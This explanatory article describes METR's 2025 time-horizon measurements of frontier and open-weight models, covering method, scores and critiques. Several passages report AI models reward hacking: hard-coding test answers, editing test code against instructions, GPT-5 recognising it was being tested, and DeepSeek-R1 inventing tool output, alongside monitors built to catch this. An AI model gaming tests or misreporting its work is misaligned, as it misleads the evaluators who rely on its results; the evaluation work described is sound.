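# METR's 2025 time-horizon measurements of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and open-weight models

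## What did METR measure, and what did a lighter measurement leave out?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether the companies building them are on track to lose control of them. An agent is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, with software that lets it run commands on a computer, read the output and continue for many steps. Donations fund most of METR's work. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free model access from them.

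Since March 2025 METR has summarized a model's abilities in one figure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon uses an 80% success rate and is always shorter. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because models get near-maximum scores on ordinary benchmarks within a few years, which leaves no common scale for comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over that period.

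In 2025 METR published time horizons for many new models. It wrote long reports on some of them, but for others it published little more than the estimate, a confidence interval and a point on a chart.

### Tasks and human times

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In one of them, which METR's David Rein describes in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the agent has to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the numbers it uses to represent words) are in scrambled order. The remaining 66 are "software atomic actions", or SWAA, which take between one and 30 seconds. A typical one asks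 which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote them to measure models from before 2023, which mostly fail at longer tasks.

METR timed the tasks by paying professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure.

METR's human task times involve judgement calls. Only 286 of 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR left out the failures. One of the paper's main authors defends this in a note on limitations (METR, 2026), arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but concedes that counting the failures would make the tasks look longer and that using an ordinary average would add about 25% to the times. Researchers had no human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so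 they estimated them. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, which matters more as models get better.

### From agent runs to a horizon

METR next puts the model into a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Staff try the combination on a small development set and adjust it until the remaining failures seem to come from the model rather than the setup. METR calls this elicitation. It then runs the combination on the full test set, with eight runs per task in the work of Kwa and colleagues and six in the procedure now described on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every run counts as either a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the threshold for success is based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for instance, the agent has to match the average score that humans reached in seven to nine hours.

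Some of the successes come from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways of looking for it in the runs of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. On RE-Bench, staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three task families where they found cheating. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so staff couldn't find cheating there by looking for unusually high scores. Instead, METR had a second model read the outputs and flag suspicious ones. Both methods produce many false alarms, so people have to check the results.

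This step can change the final number substantially. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR checked 385 runs with a monitor, which flagged 27. Human reviewers judged 14 of those to be real cheating. Rescoring the 14 as failures lowered the 50% time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Write t for the human time a task takes, h50 and h80 for the two horizons, and β for the steepness of the curve. The predicted chance of success is

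P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h50 − log₂ t)))

When t equals h50 the bracket is zero and the chance is one half, as the definition requires. The steepness follows from the 80% time horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so at t = h80 the term β (log₂ h50 − log₂ h80) has to equal ln 4, which gives

β = ln 4 / log₂(h50 / h80)

In the data file that METR published in June 2025, o3 has an h50 of 92.2 minutes and an h80 of 20.4 minutes. The first is 4.5 times the second, or 2.18 doublings, so β is 1.386 / 2.18, about 0.64. The formula then gives o3 a 74% chance of success on a 30-minute task, which is 1.62 doublings shorter than h50, and a 29% chance on a 4-hour task, which is 1.38 doublings longer. At eight hours the chance is still 18%. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success roughly in half, so the chance of success declines gradually and passes 50% at 92 minutes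 without a sudden drop.

These percentages come from the curve, and the real success rates scatter around it. Kwa and colleagues call the fit fairly good but point to a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks of under a minute and the longer HCAST tasks. The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% time horizon is not an independent measurement. According to the 2026 note, a model that gets better at very long tasks can get a lower 80% time horizon because the curve becomes flatter.

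Finally, METR calculates a confidence interval by resampling the data 10,000 times, drawing first task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and refitting the curve each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. For o3 it runs from 46 to 169 minutes, about a factor of two on either side of the estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Easier tasks raise every model's estimate, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than any single figure, as long as they use the same tasks. According to the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, METR ran o3 on an older version of the suite as well as a newer one so that it could go on the trend chart. Kwa and colleagues estimate about 110 minutes for o3, well inside the interval.

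### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can take over every job made up of two-hour pieces. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most real work involves other people and background that nobody wrote down. The human times also come from newcomers. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. Horizons differ even more by subject, and METR's follow-up work found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using it.

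The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is partly an average of tasks it always completes and tasks it always fails, so it doesn't mean an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

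### Three kinds of publication

METR used this method for all its 2025 estimates, but how much it published alongside them varied widely. The *Evaluation reports* list on its website marks each report as either a partnership with the developer or a study with no company involvement. Some other models have a time horizon but no entry on that list.

| What METR published | Main examples from 2025 |
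|---|---|
| Report in partnership with the developer | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) |
| Report with no company involvement | DeepSeek-V3 (February), DeepSeek-R1 (March), a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models (June) |
| Estimate with no report | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; xAI's Grok 4; Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking |

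Working with OpenAI allowed METR to do more than measure GPT-5's time horizon. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes three weeks of work by METR, which found a horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes. METR could also read some of the model's reasoning traces, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. A monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear sign of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. However, people reading the traces noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested. In one run it correctly identified the task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge.

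OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions that outsiders could not settle by running the model. It stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the results. These answers matter because the measured horizon depends on how well the model's capabilities are elicited. If OpenAI had a much better scaffold in-house, METR's figure would be too low, and METR could not detect the error from its own data.

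METR concluded from all this that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, seriously mislead its developers or sabotage their work, or obtain and keep the resources to run outside human control. It expected this to stay true for some further development. A time horizon alone cannot support such conclusions, and METR attached none to the time horizons it published on their own. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes the GPT-5 evaluation in full under risk assessment, but covers Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in one sentence under "Other evaluations".

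For anyone using the numbers, the smaller checks may be the bigger loss. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, for example, includes an analysis without seven tasks that looked broken or unfair, which raises the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. It also compares other scaffolds and shows how the horizon changes with the token budget, the amount of text the model may process in one attempt. METR describes checks for reward hacking and token budgets as part of its normal procedure, so the models without reports presumably went through them too, but there is no report showing the results.

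Working with a company also has drawbacks. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did not verify OpenAI's answers to the checklist. It also had little time. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected the model it was testing, and two days later it sent OpenAI a draft. Reports with no company involvement don't need company approval or rely on unverified answers, but they lack inside information. For *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), for example, METR had no affiliation with DeepSeek and tested a copy of the model that a third party hosted.

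### Contact without a report

METR did have dealings with developers in the last row of the table. It has run pilot risk assessments with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* names xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens. Anthropic is the clearest case. METR published a partnership report on Claude 3.7 in April 2025, shortly before Claude 4 came out, and did not publish another on an Anthropic model until September 2026, when it covered Claude Opus 5.5. The two kept working together in between. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November records a review of Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, and METR later disclosed that one of its staff members spent three weeks in 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents.

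METR may have made other assessments that it did not publish. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that METR treats its relationships with AI companies as confidential, and that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. The public record doesn't show whether METR saw Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro before release.

### Which models METR measures

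METR says it publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI, but it also measures some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It does not promise to cover every model, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable ones.

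The update log on the results page has no entry for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although METR evaluated all three, according to its progress report. The log's dates also differ from those of METR's reports. The DeepSeek-R1 report is dated March 5 and its log entry March 6, while the GPT-5 log entry is dated August 6 and the report August 7. DeepSeek-V3 entered the log on June 27, more than four months after METR's first report on it. A log date shows roughly when a model joined the chart, but it can be far from the date when METR first published results for that model.

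## How did the Claude 4 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 score?

METR announced many of these scores in short posts on X, often weeks after the model came out. The table gives the first published figures in minutes, with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 for comparison.

| Model | Released (2025) | Score published (2025) | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 16 | April 16 (log) | 92 | 46–169 | 20 |
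| Claude Opus 4 | May 22 | July 1 | 80 | 44–144* | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22 | July 1 | 65 | 38–132* | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | June 5 | July or early August | 39 | 19–70 | – |
| Grok 4 | July 9 | July 20 (log) | 110 | 48–232 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5 | August 6 (log) | 105 | 50–195 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 7 | August 7 | 137 | 60–270 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29 | October 9 | 113 | 59–252* | – |
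| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24 | December 19 (log) | 289 | 109–1,225 | 27 |

A dash means no figure. Dates marked "log" come from METR's update log and are approximate. Intervals with an asterisk come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Its figures for the original task suite differ slightly from those first announced: 86 minutes for Opus 4, 75 for Sonnet 4 and 122 for Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's interval comes from *Gemini 2.5 hits 39-minute mark on METR benchmark*, an article on the news site AIgazine. The 80% horizons for Opus 4 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that followed METR's announcements as they appeared.

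### Grok 4's flatter curve

xAI's Grok 4 briefly had the longest 50% time horizon METR had published, 18 minutes longer than o3's. The lead was statistically weak, since Grok 4 came out ahead in only about three quarters of METR's resamples, and two equally good models would each lead in about half. At 80% success, Grok 4 was behind both o3 and Opus 4.

The 15-minute figure for Grok 4's 80% horizon comes from a comment on the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The comment lists the ratio of each model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon. Grok 4's ratio is 7.14, so METR's 50% horizon of 109 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. This looks right, because the comment's ratio for Opus 4.5, 10.64, agrees with METR's own figures (289 divided by 27 is 10.7), and its ratio for o3 is close. When GPT-5 came out, tdko still listed o3 and Opus 4 as the joint leaders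 at 80% success, with 20 minutes each, so Grok 4 must have been lower.

A ratio of 7.14 is 2.84 doublings. In METR's formula that makes the steepness β equal to 1.386 / 2.84, or about 0.49, compared with 0.64 for o3. Opus 4.5 has a flatter curve still, with β at about 0.41. These are the success rates that the formula predicts:

| Human time for the task | o3 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
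| 1 minute | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 minutes | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 61% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 29% | 37% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 18% | 26% | 43% |

The curves for o3 and Grok 4 cross at a task length of about 50 minutes. o3 does better on shorter tasks and Grok 4 on longer ones, so which model has the longer time horizon depends on the success rate chosen. The formula also puts Opus 4.5 behind o3 on tasks of less than about 12 minutes, which is hard to believe because Opus 4.5 was released seven months later.

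One possible cause is a handful of failures on very easy tasks. A forum user who looked at METR's charts of success by task length reported that Grok 4 failed some tasks of two to four seconds and some of two to four minutes, and did very badly on those of two to four hours. METR has no report on Grok 4 that could confirm this, but such failures would flatten the curve. The fit penalizes each failed run by the negative logarithm of the curve's predicted probability of failure. Failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds a penalty of 6.9, while failing one with a predicted rate of 50% adds 0.69. One failure on a trivial task therefore counts about as much as ten on hard tasks, and a flatter curve reduces the total penalty.

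METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the February 2026 model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially, because it was so close to the top of the task suite. The analysis leaves out Grok 4, but the same correction would probably raise its 80% horizon and have little effect on its 50% horizon.

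A more basic reason not to make much of Grok 4's low 80% horizon is that the differences in steepness between models seem to be largely noise. METR also tested about a dozen ways of fitting the data by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it, and the predictions were best when every model had the same steepness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's chart, also uses a shared steepness as its baseline. With a shared steepness, models always rank the same at 80% as at 50%, so o3 and Grok 4 could not swap places.

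METR accepted the flat curve for Opus 4.5 and attributed it to the model's unusually good performance on long tasks. It was more skeptical about the upper end of its confidence interval, 20 hours and 25 minutes. It said it would be surprised if the true 50% horizon were that long, but the suite had too few long tasks to rule it out. A post with "444 billion minutes" in its title shows how extrapolating a flat curve can give an extreme result. It proposes a different measure, the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. Opus 4.5's success rate falls with task length about as slowly as the testers' does, so the two curves meet only at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the estimate drops to 36 minutes. The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure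 seriously.

### Why did Gemini 2.5 Pro score so low?

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 39-minute time horizon was less than half of o3's and shorter than the 56 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model more than three months older. tdko called the result worse than expected "given how good the model is otherwise".

Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on other tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives it 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where o3 got 82% and Opus 4 got 76%. On mock papers for AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, it tied with o3 at 84%, and Opus 4 got 64%. *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the model led LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers.

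The most likely explanation is that those tests reward a good answer, while METR's tasks require a model to run commands, notice what went wrong and try something else. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to models using tools better and adapting to their mistakes. Other results fit this explanation. A commenter in tdko's thread noted that Gemini scored only 59.6% on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, and put the equivalent horizon at roughly 50 minutes. On GDPval, which Epoch AI lists as an agent benchmark, Gemini got 23% and o3 got 31%. METR published no breakdown of Gemini's failures, so this explanation remains conjecture.

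METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) shows that large gaps in time horizon between subjects are normal. In his January 2026 note on limitations for METR, Thomas Kwa gives the extreme example of making coffee in the real world, for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about two minutes.

METR's scaffold could also have suited Gemini badly. METR later ran five models, not including Gemini, on the same tasks with both its old and its new evaluation software. The change in software moved o3's time horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. But Gemini's time horizon would have had to be 2.4 times as long to match o3's, a far larger change than either of these.

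Chance is unlikely to explain o3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors in the two scores are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the published intervals give o3 about a 97% chance of really being ahead. The same calculation gives Grok 4 only a 63% chance of being ahead of o3, but METR's resamples put that at about 75% because they account for both models having faced the same tasks. The chance that o3 is ahead of Gemini on tasks like METR's is therefore probably higher than 97%.

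### Seven hours, thirty hours and the measured horizons

Anthropic advertised much longer times than METR measured. It said that Opus 4 had worked for seven hours on one job and that Sonnet 4.5 could work for more than 30 hours. METR's 50% horizons were 80 minutes for Opus 4 and 113 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, about 5 and 16 times shorter.

Anthropic's figures measure how long the model ran, while METR's measure how long the tasks take humans. Running time depends on how fast the model produces text, how long its programs take and how often it tries an approach that fails. One critic in tdko's thread noted that anyone could make an old model "work" for 30 hours by slowing it down enough. AIgazine's article makes a related mistake, reversing the roles of humans and AI systems when it describes METR's benchmark as a test of how long AI systems need for tasks that humans have an even chance of finishing.

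Converting the running time into human working time does not reconcile the two figures. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a successful 30-hour run might represent a hundred or more hours of human work. But the run might also consist of many small jobs done one after another, which METR does not count as one long task. For example, it treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long coding session can be similar, especially if the model can test each piece before it starts the next.

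A company can also pick its best example, while METR counts every failure. On METR's curve, a model with Opus 4's 50% horizon of 80 minutes and 80% horizon of 20 minutes would complete about 16% of tasks that take a person seven hours. One successful seven-hour job is therefore compatible with METR's result. Anthropic's statement would contradict that result only if it meant that Opus 4 could do such jobs about half the time, and it gives no success rate.

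### Does the ranking mean anything?

METR first published time horizons between 105 and 137 minutes for Opus 4.1, Grok 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Their order means very little. Grok 4 was first announced at 110 minutes and Opus 4.1 at 105, but in the figures for the original suite that METR listed in January 2026, Grok 4 was at 109 and Opus 4.1 at 114. Changing the evaluation software changed Sonnet 4.5's horizon by 42 minutes, more than the gap between the highest and lowest of the four.

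Kwa similarly writes in his note for METR that it makes "little sense" to care whether a new model is just below the frontier, 10% above it or 20% above it. Grok 4's lead over o3 was 20%. Kwa had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, but either would put it well ahead of every other model in the table.

A harsher criticism appeared on a forum the day METR published the score for Opus 4.5. During 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four, but the critic counted only 14 tasks in METR's suite that take people between one and four hours. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could noticeably change a model's horizon. Many of these tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs, and the HCAST paper describes the topic of every task, so a company that wanted a better score could write or buy training material on those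 topics. The critic did not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, but argued that METR's scores could rise faster than general ability because companies were working on the same skills for commercial reasons.

The critic was right about the small number of tasks, and METR's wide intervals already reflect it. The gaming argument is weaker, because targeted training on the 14 tasks is an unlikely explanation for Opus 4.5's score. One reader replied that most of the model's improvement came on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, outside the range in question. Opus 4.5 completed about half of those but only about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours. This pattern also conflicts with the assumption behind METR's curve that longer tasks are harder. With so few tasks in each range, a task's subject can matter more than its length, and the critic suspected that Anthropic was avoiding cybersecurity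 training for safety reasons.

METR later checked whether public tasks inflate the scores. About 15% of the enlarged suite is public, and for most models, leaving those tasks out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon dropped by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done so well on the RE-Bench research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. This is good evidence against leaked answers, but it doesn't resolve the critic's main worry, because a company that trained on similar material would improve on the private tasks too.

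The critic also reproduced METR's upward trend using only each model's average score and an assumed steepness for the logistic curve, and argued that horizons therefore add little to ordinary test scores. Another reader explained why this works. If the tasks are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, a model that completes 60% of them has a 50% horizon close to the length that 60% of the tasks fall below, whatever curve one fits. Kwa similarly describes the horizon as a way to convert a benchmark score into something people can compare with human work. So the ranking depends heavily on which tasks METR chose and little on the logistic curve.

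Kwa concedes part of the critic's case about training. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which Kwa calls hard. Kwa also agrees that the suite, though large enough at first, was becoming too small because it lacked tasks longer than two hours. Measuring horizons at higher success rates would take far more tasks. A 99% horizon would need around 300 varied tasks at each length, with fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

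## How far behind were the open-weight models?

In METR's 2025 measurements, the best open-weight models were about four to eight months behind closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or retrain it, and the developer can't take it back. The lag therefore gives a rough idea of how long only a few companies control an ability.

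### The DeepSeek and Qwen study

In June 2025 METR tested six models from Chinese companies, four from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and also used the very short SWAA tasks. METR accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting them.

All six models ran in versions of Triframe, a scaffold that METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* describes. At each step, the model writes a plan, then proposes three commands based on the plan and three without using it. The model rates each command twice, and Triframe runs the one with the highest average rating.

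The two R1 models, which reason at length before they answer, could use up to 8 million tokens per run, and the other four could use up to 2 million. METR expected that only Qwen2.5-72B would have gained much from more tokens, but the connection to that model was too unreliable to try a larger budget. Staff spent about one workday on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier models.

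To catch cheating, METR had OpenAI's o4-mini rate the transcripts from 0 to 10, and staff read every run that scored 8 or more. They confirmed 15 attempts to cheat by DeepSeek-R1-0528, 10 by DeepSeek-V3 and two to six by each of the others. Most often the model hard-coded answers to the test cases or edited the testing code after METR had told it not to. METR set the scores for these attempts to zero. None had earned full marks, so the correction probably changed the horizons very little.

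### Working out the lag

The table compares each open-weight model with the closed models that held the record for the longest 50% time horizon. The lag is the time since the release of the last record-holder that the open-weight model roughly matched. Horizons are in minutes, with METR's 95% interval in parentheses for the six models in the June study. The last two rows use METR's later data for the same suite, Time Horizon 1.0.

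| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Last record-holder matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | 0.4 | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 (2.2–11) | 0.9 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 4 |
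| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (October 2024) | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 | 7 | o1 (December 2024) | 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 | 12 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 8 |

The 27-month figure for Qwen2-72B overstates its lag, because no closed model set a record in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 came out 15 months before Qwen2-72B and had more than twice its time horizon, so the true lag is between 15 and 27 months.

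DeepSeek-V3 cut the lag to six months, and R1 cut it to four. The lag then grew again because the closed models improved faster. Between January and May 2025, DeepSeek's longest horizon rose only from 27 to 31 minutes, while the longest closed-model horizon rose from 39 minutes (o1) to 92 minutes (o3).

These lags are imprecise. If R1-0528's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, 13 minutes, its nearest match would be GPT-4o, which came out a year earlier. If it were at the top, 64 minutes, R1-0528 would beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out only three months earlier. The real uncertainty is smaller than this range suggests, because the closed models were tested on much the same tasks.

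As with Grok 4, the result depends on the success rate chosen. R1-0528 had the longest 50% horizon of the four DeepSeek models but the shortest 80% horizon, slightly below V3's. At 80%, the latest model it matched was the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a lag of 11 months. But the interval around its 80% horizon runs from 1 to 11 minutes and easily covers the other three DeepSeek scores, so the lower score is weak evidence that R1-0528 was less reliable than R1.

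### Why the first DeepSeek scores were higher

METR had already published longer horizons for two of these models. It estimated about 30 minutes for V3 in February 2025, then about 35 minutes for R1 and just under 33 for V3 in March. By June, its estimates had dropped to 27 minutes for R1 and 18 for V3.

The models hadn't become worse, but the tasks and some of the scoring had changed. METR used 83 tasks in February and 76 in March, all of which took people at least five minutes. The June study had more tasks, including the SWAA tasks, which take people a few seconds. In February, a run needed a score of 0.8 to count as a success on any task, but by March each task had its own threshold. The March report warned that the result was sensitive to the choice of tasks and that a larger set would probably give a more accurate figure.

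The comparisons with closed models changed less than the time-horizon estimates did. V3 was about level with the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both February and June, and R1 was slightly ahead of o1-preview in both March and June. But METR found R1 "much worse" than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in March, and only two minutes behind it in June.

METR put the lag at six months in February and seven in March. The March figure is longer than the four months in the table, apparently because METR counted back from the date of its report rather than from R1's release in January.

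METR was surprised in March that R1's reasoning helped so little. R1 had beaten V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a test of short programming problems, but by only 7 on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified. On METR's tasks, R1 often failed to recover from its mistakes and sometimes made up the output of a tool it had never called.

### gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking

The next open-weight model on METR's chart was gpt-oss-120b, which the American company OpenAI released in August 2025. METR measured its 50% horizon at 45 minutes, longer than o1's but shorter than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out more than five months earlier.

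Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in November with a time horizon of 58 minutes. The original Kimi K2, released in July 2025, is a separate model and does not appear in METR's update log. METR's confidence intervals are wide, so the difference between Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b could easily be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the gap to the closed models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added to the chart on the same day as Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon almost three times as long.

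CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking independently in November. It found Kimi to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still weaker than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on cybersecurity and software tasks that require an agent. Opus 4 was more than five months older than Kimi, so this fits METR's estimate of eight months. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent:

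| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
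| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 75.0 |

Kimi beat Opus 4 on the science and mathematics questions, and beat GPT-5 on the mathematics. But like Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell behind on agent tasks. The lag would have been much shorter, or zero, if it had been measured with exam-style questions.

CAISI and METR measured different gains from DeepSeek's May update. R1-0528 scored far higher than R1 on all three of CAISI's agent tests and more than doubled its Cybench score, but METR's time-horizon estimate rose by only four minutes. METR may have got better performance out of the original R1. In March it found that R1 could not make tool calls in the standard format, so it had the model write its commands as marked blocks of text. If CAISI tested without that workaround, R1's scores would have suffered more than R1-0528's. This explanation is a guess, and noise in METR's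 estimates could also account for much of the difference.

### Did METR underestimate them?

METR can't always use the developer's own service to test an open-weight model. Most of its tasks are private, and a company that stored them could later train on them. METR therefore looks for a host that deletes all data after use and runs the model reliably and correctly. For its first DeepSeek tests, it used the hosting company Fireworks to keep the tasks out of DeepSeek's training data. It had to drop about 3% of R1's runs because unstable connections caused them to time out.

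Dropped runs distort a score little if they are random. A host that runs the model incorrectly is a bigger problem, because the model still answers but fails more often. METR tested Kimi on a host called Novita AI and lists the host's name with the score. The score therefore applies to Novita's copy of the model, but the listing isn't evidence that the copy was faulty.

Hosts can save money by storing a model's parameters at lower precision, which can make its answers worse. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* says Moonshot AI trained Kimi to run at a low precision called INT4 and measured all its published scores that way, so this common concern probably matters less here. Errors in handling tool calls would be more harmful, since Moonshot designed Kimi to make 200 to 300 calls in a row.

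Moonshot also reported 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 15 points above CAISI's result, but it used its own test software and a system prompt rewritten for the task. The difference shows how much the setup can matter. It doesn't mean CAISI or METR treated Kimi unfairly, because developers of closed models also tune their own tests.

Limited elicitation is the stronger reason to suspect that the DeepSeek scores were too low. V3 did poorly in METR's basic scaffold, which worked well for most leading models, and improved significantly when METR switched to Triframe. R1 improved noticeably on the development tasks in less than a week of adjustments. The one workday METR spent on each model in June may well have left room for improvement. R1-0528's time horizon was only eight minutes shorter than o1's, and matching o1 would have cut its lag from seven months to less than six. To match o3, its horizon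 would have had to triple.

Retraining could have helped more than a better scaffold. V3 tended to behave like a chatbot and often repeated the same failed action. METR speculated that basic training for agent work could significantly increase its abilities, though elsewhere in the report it guessed that such training would not significantly change the results. Anyone can do this training on an open-weight model, whereas outsiders mostly have to use a closed model as the developer offers it. METR's figure is therefore closer to the least V3 could do than to the most it could do with further training.

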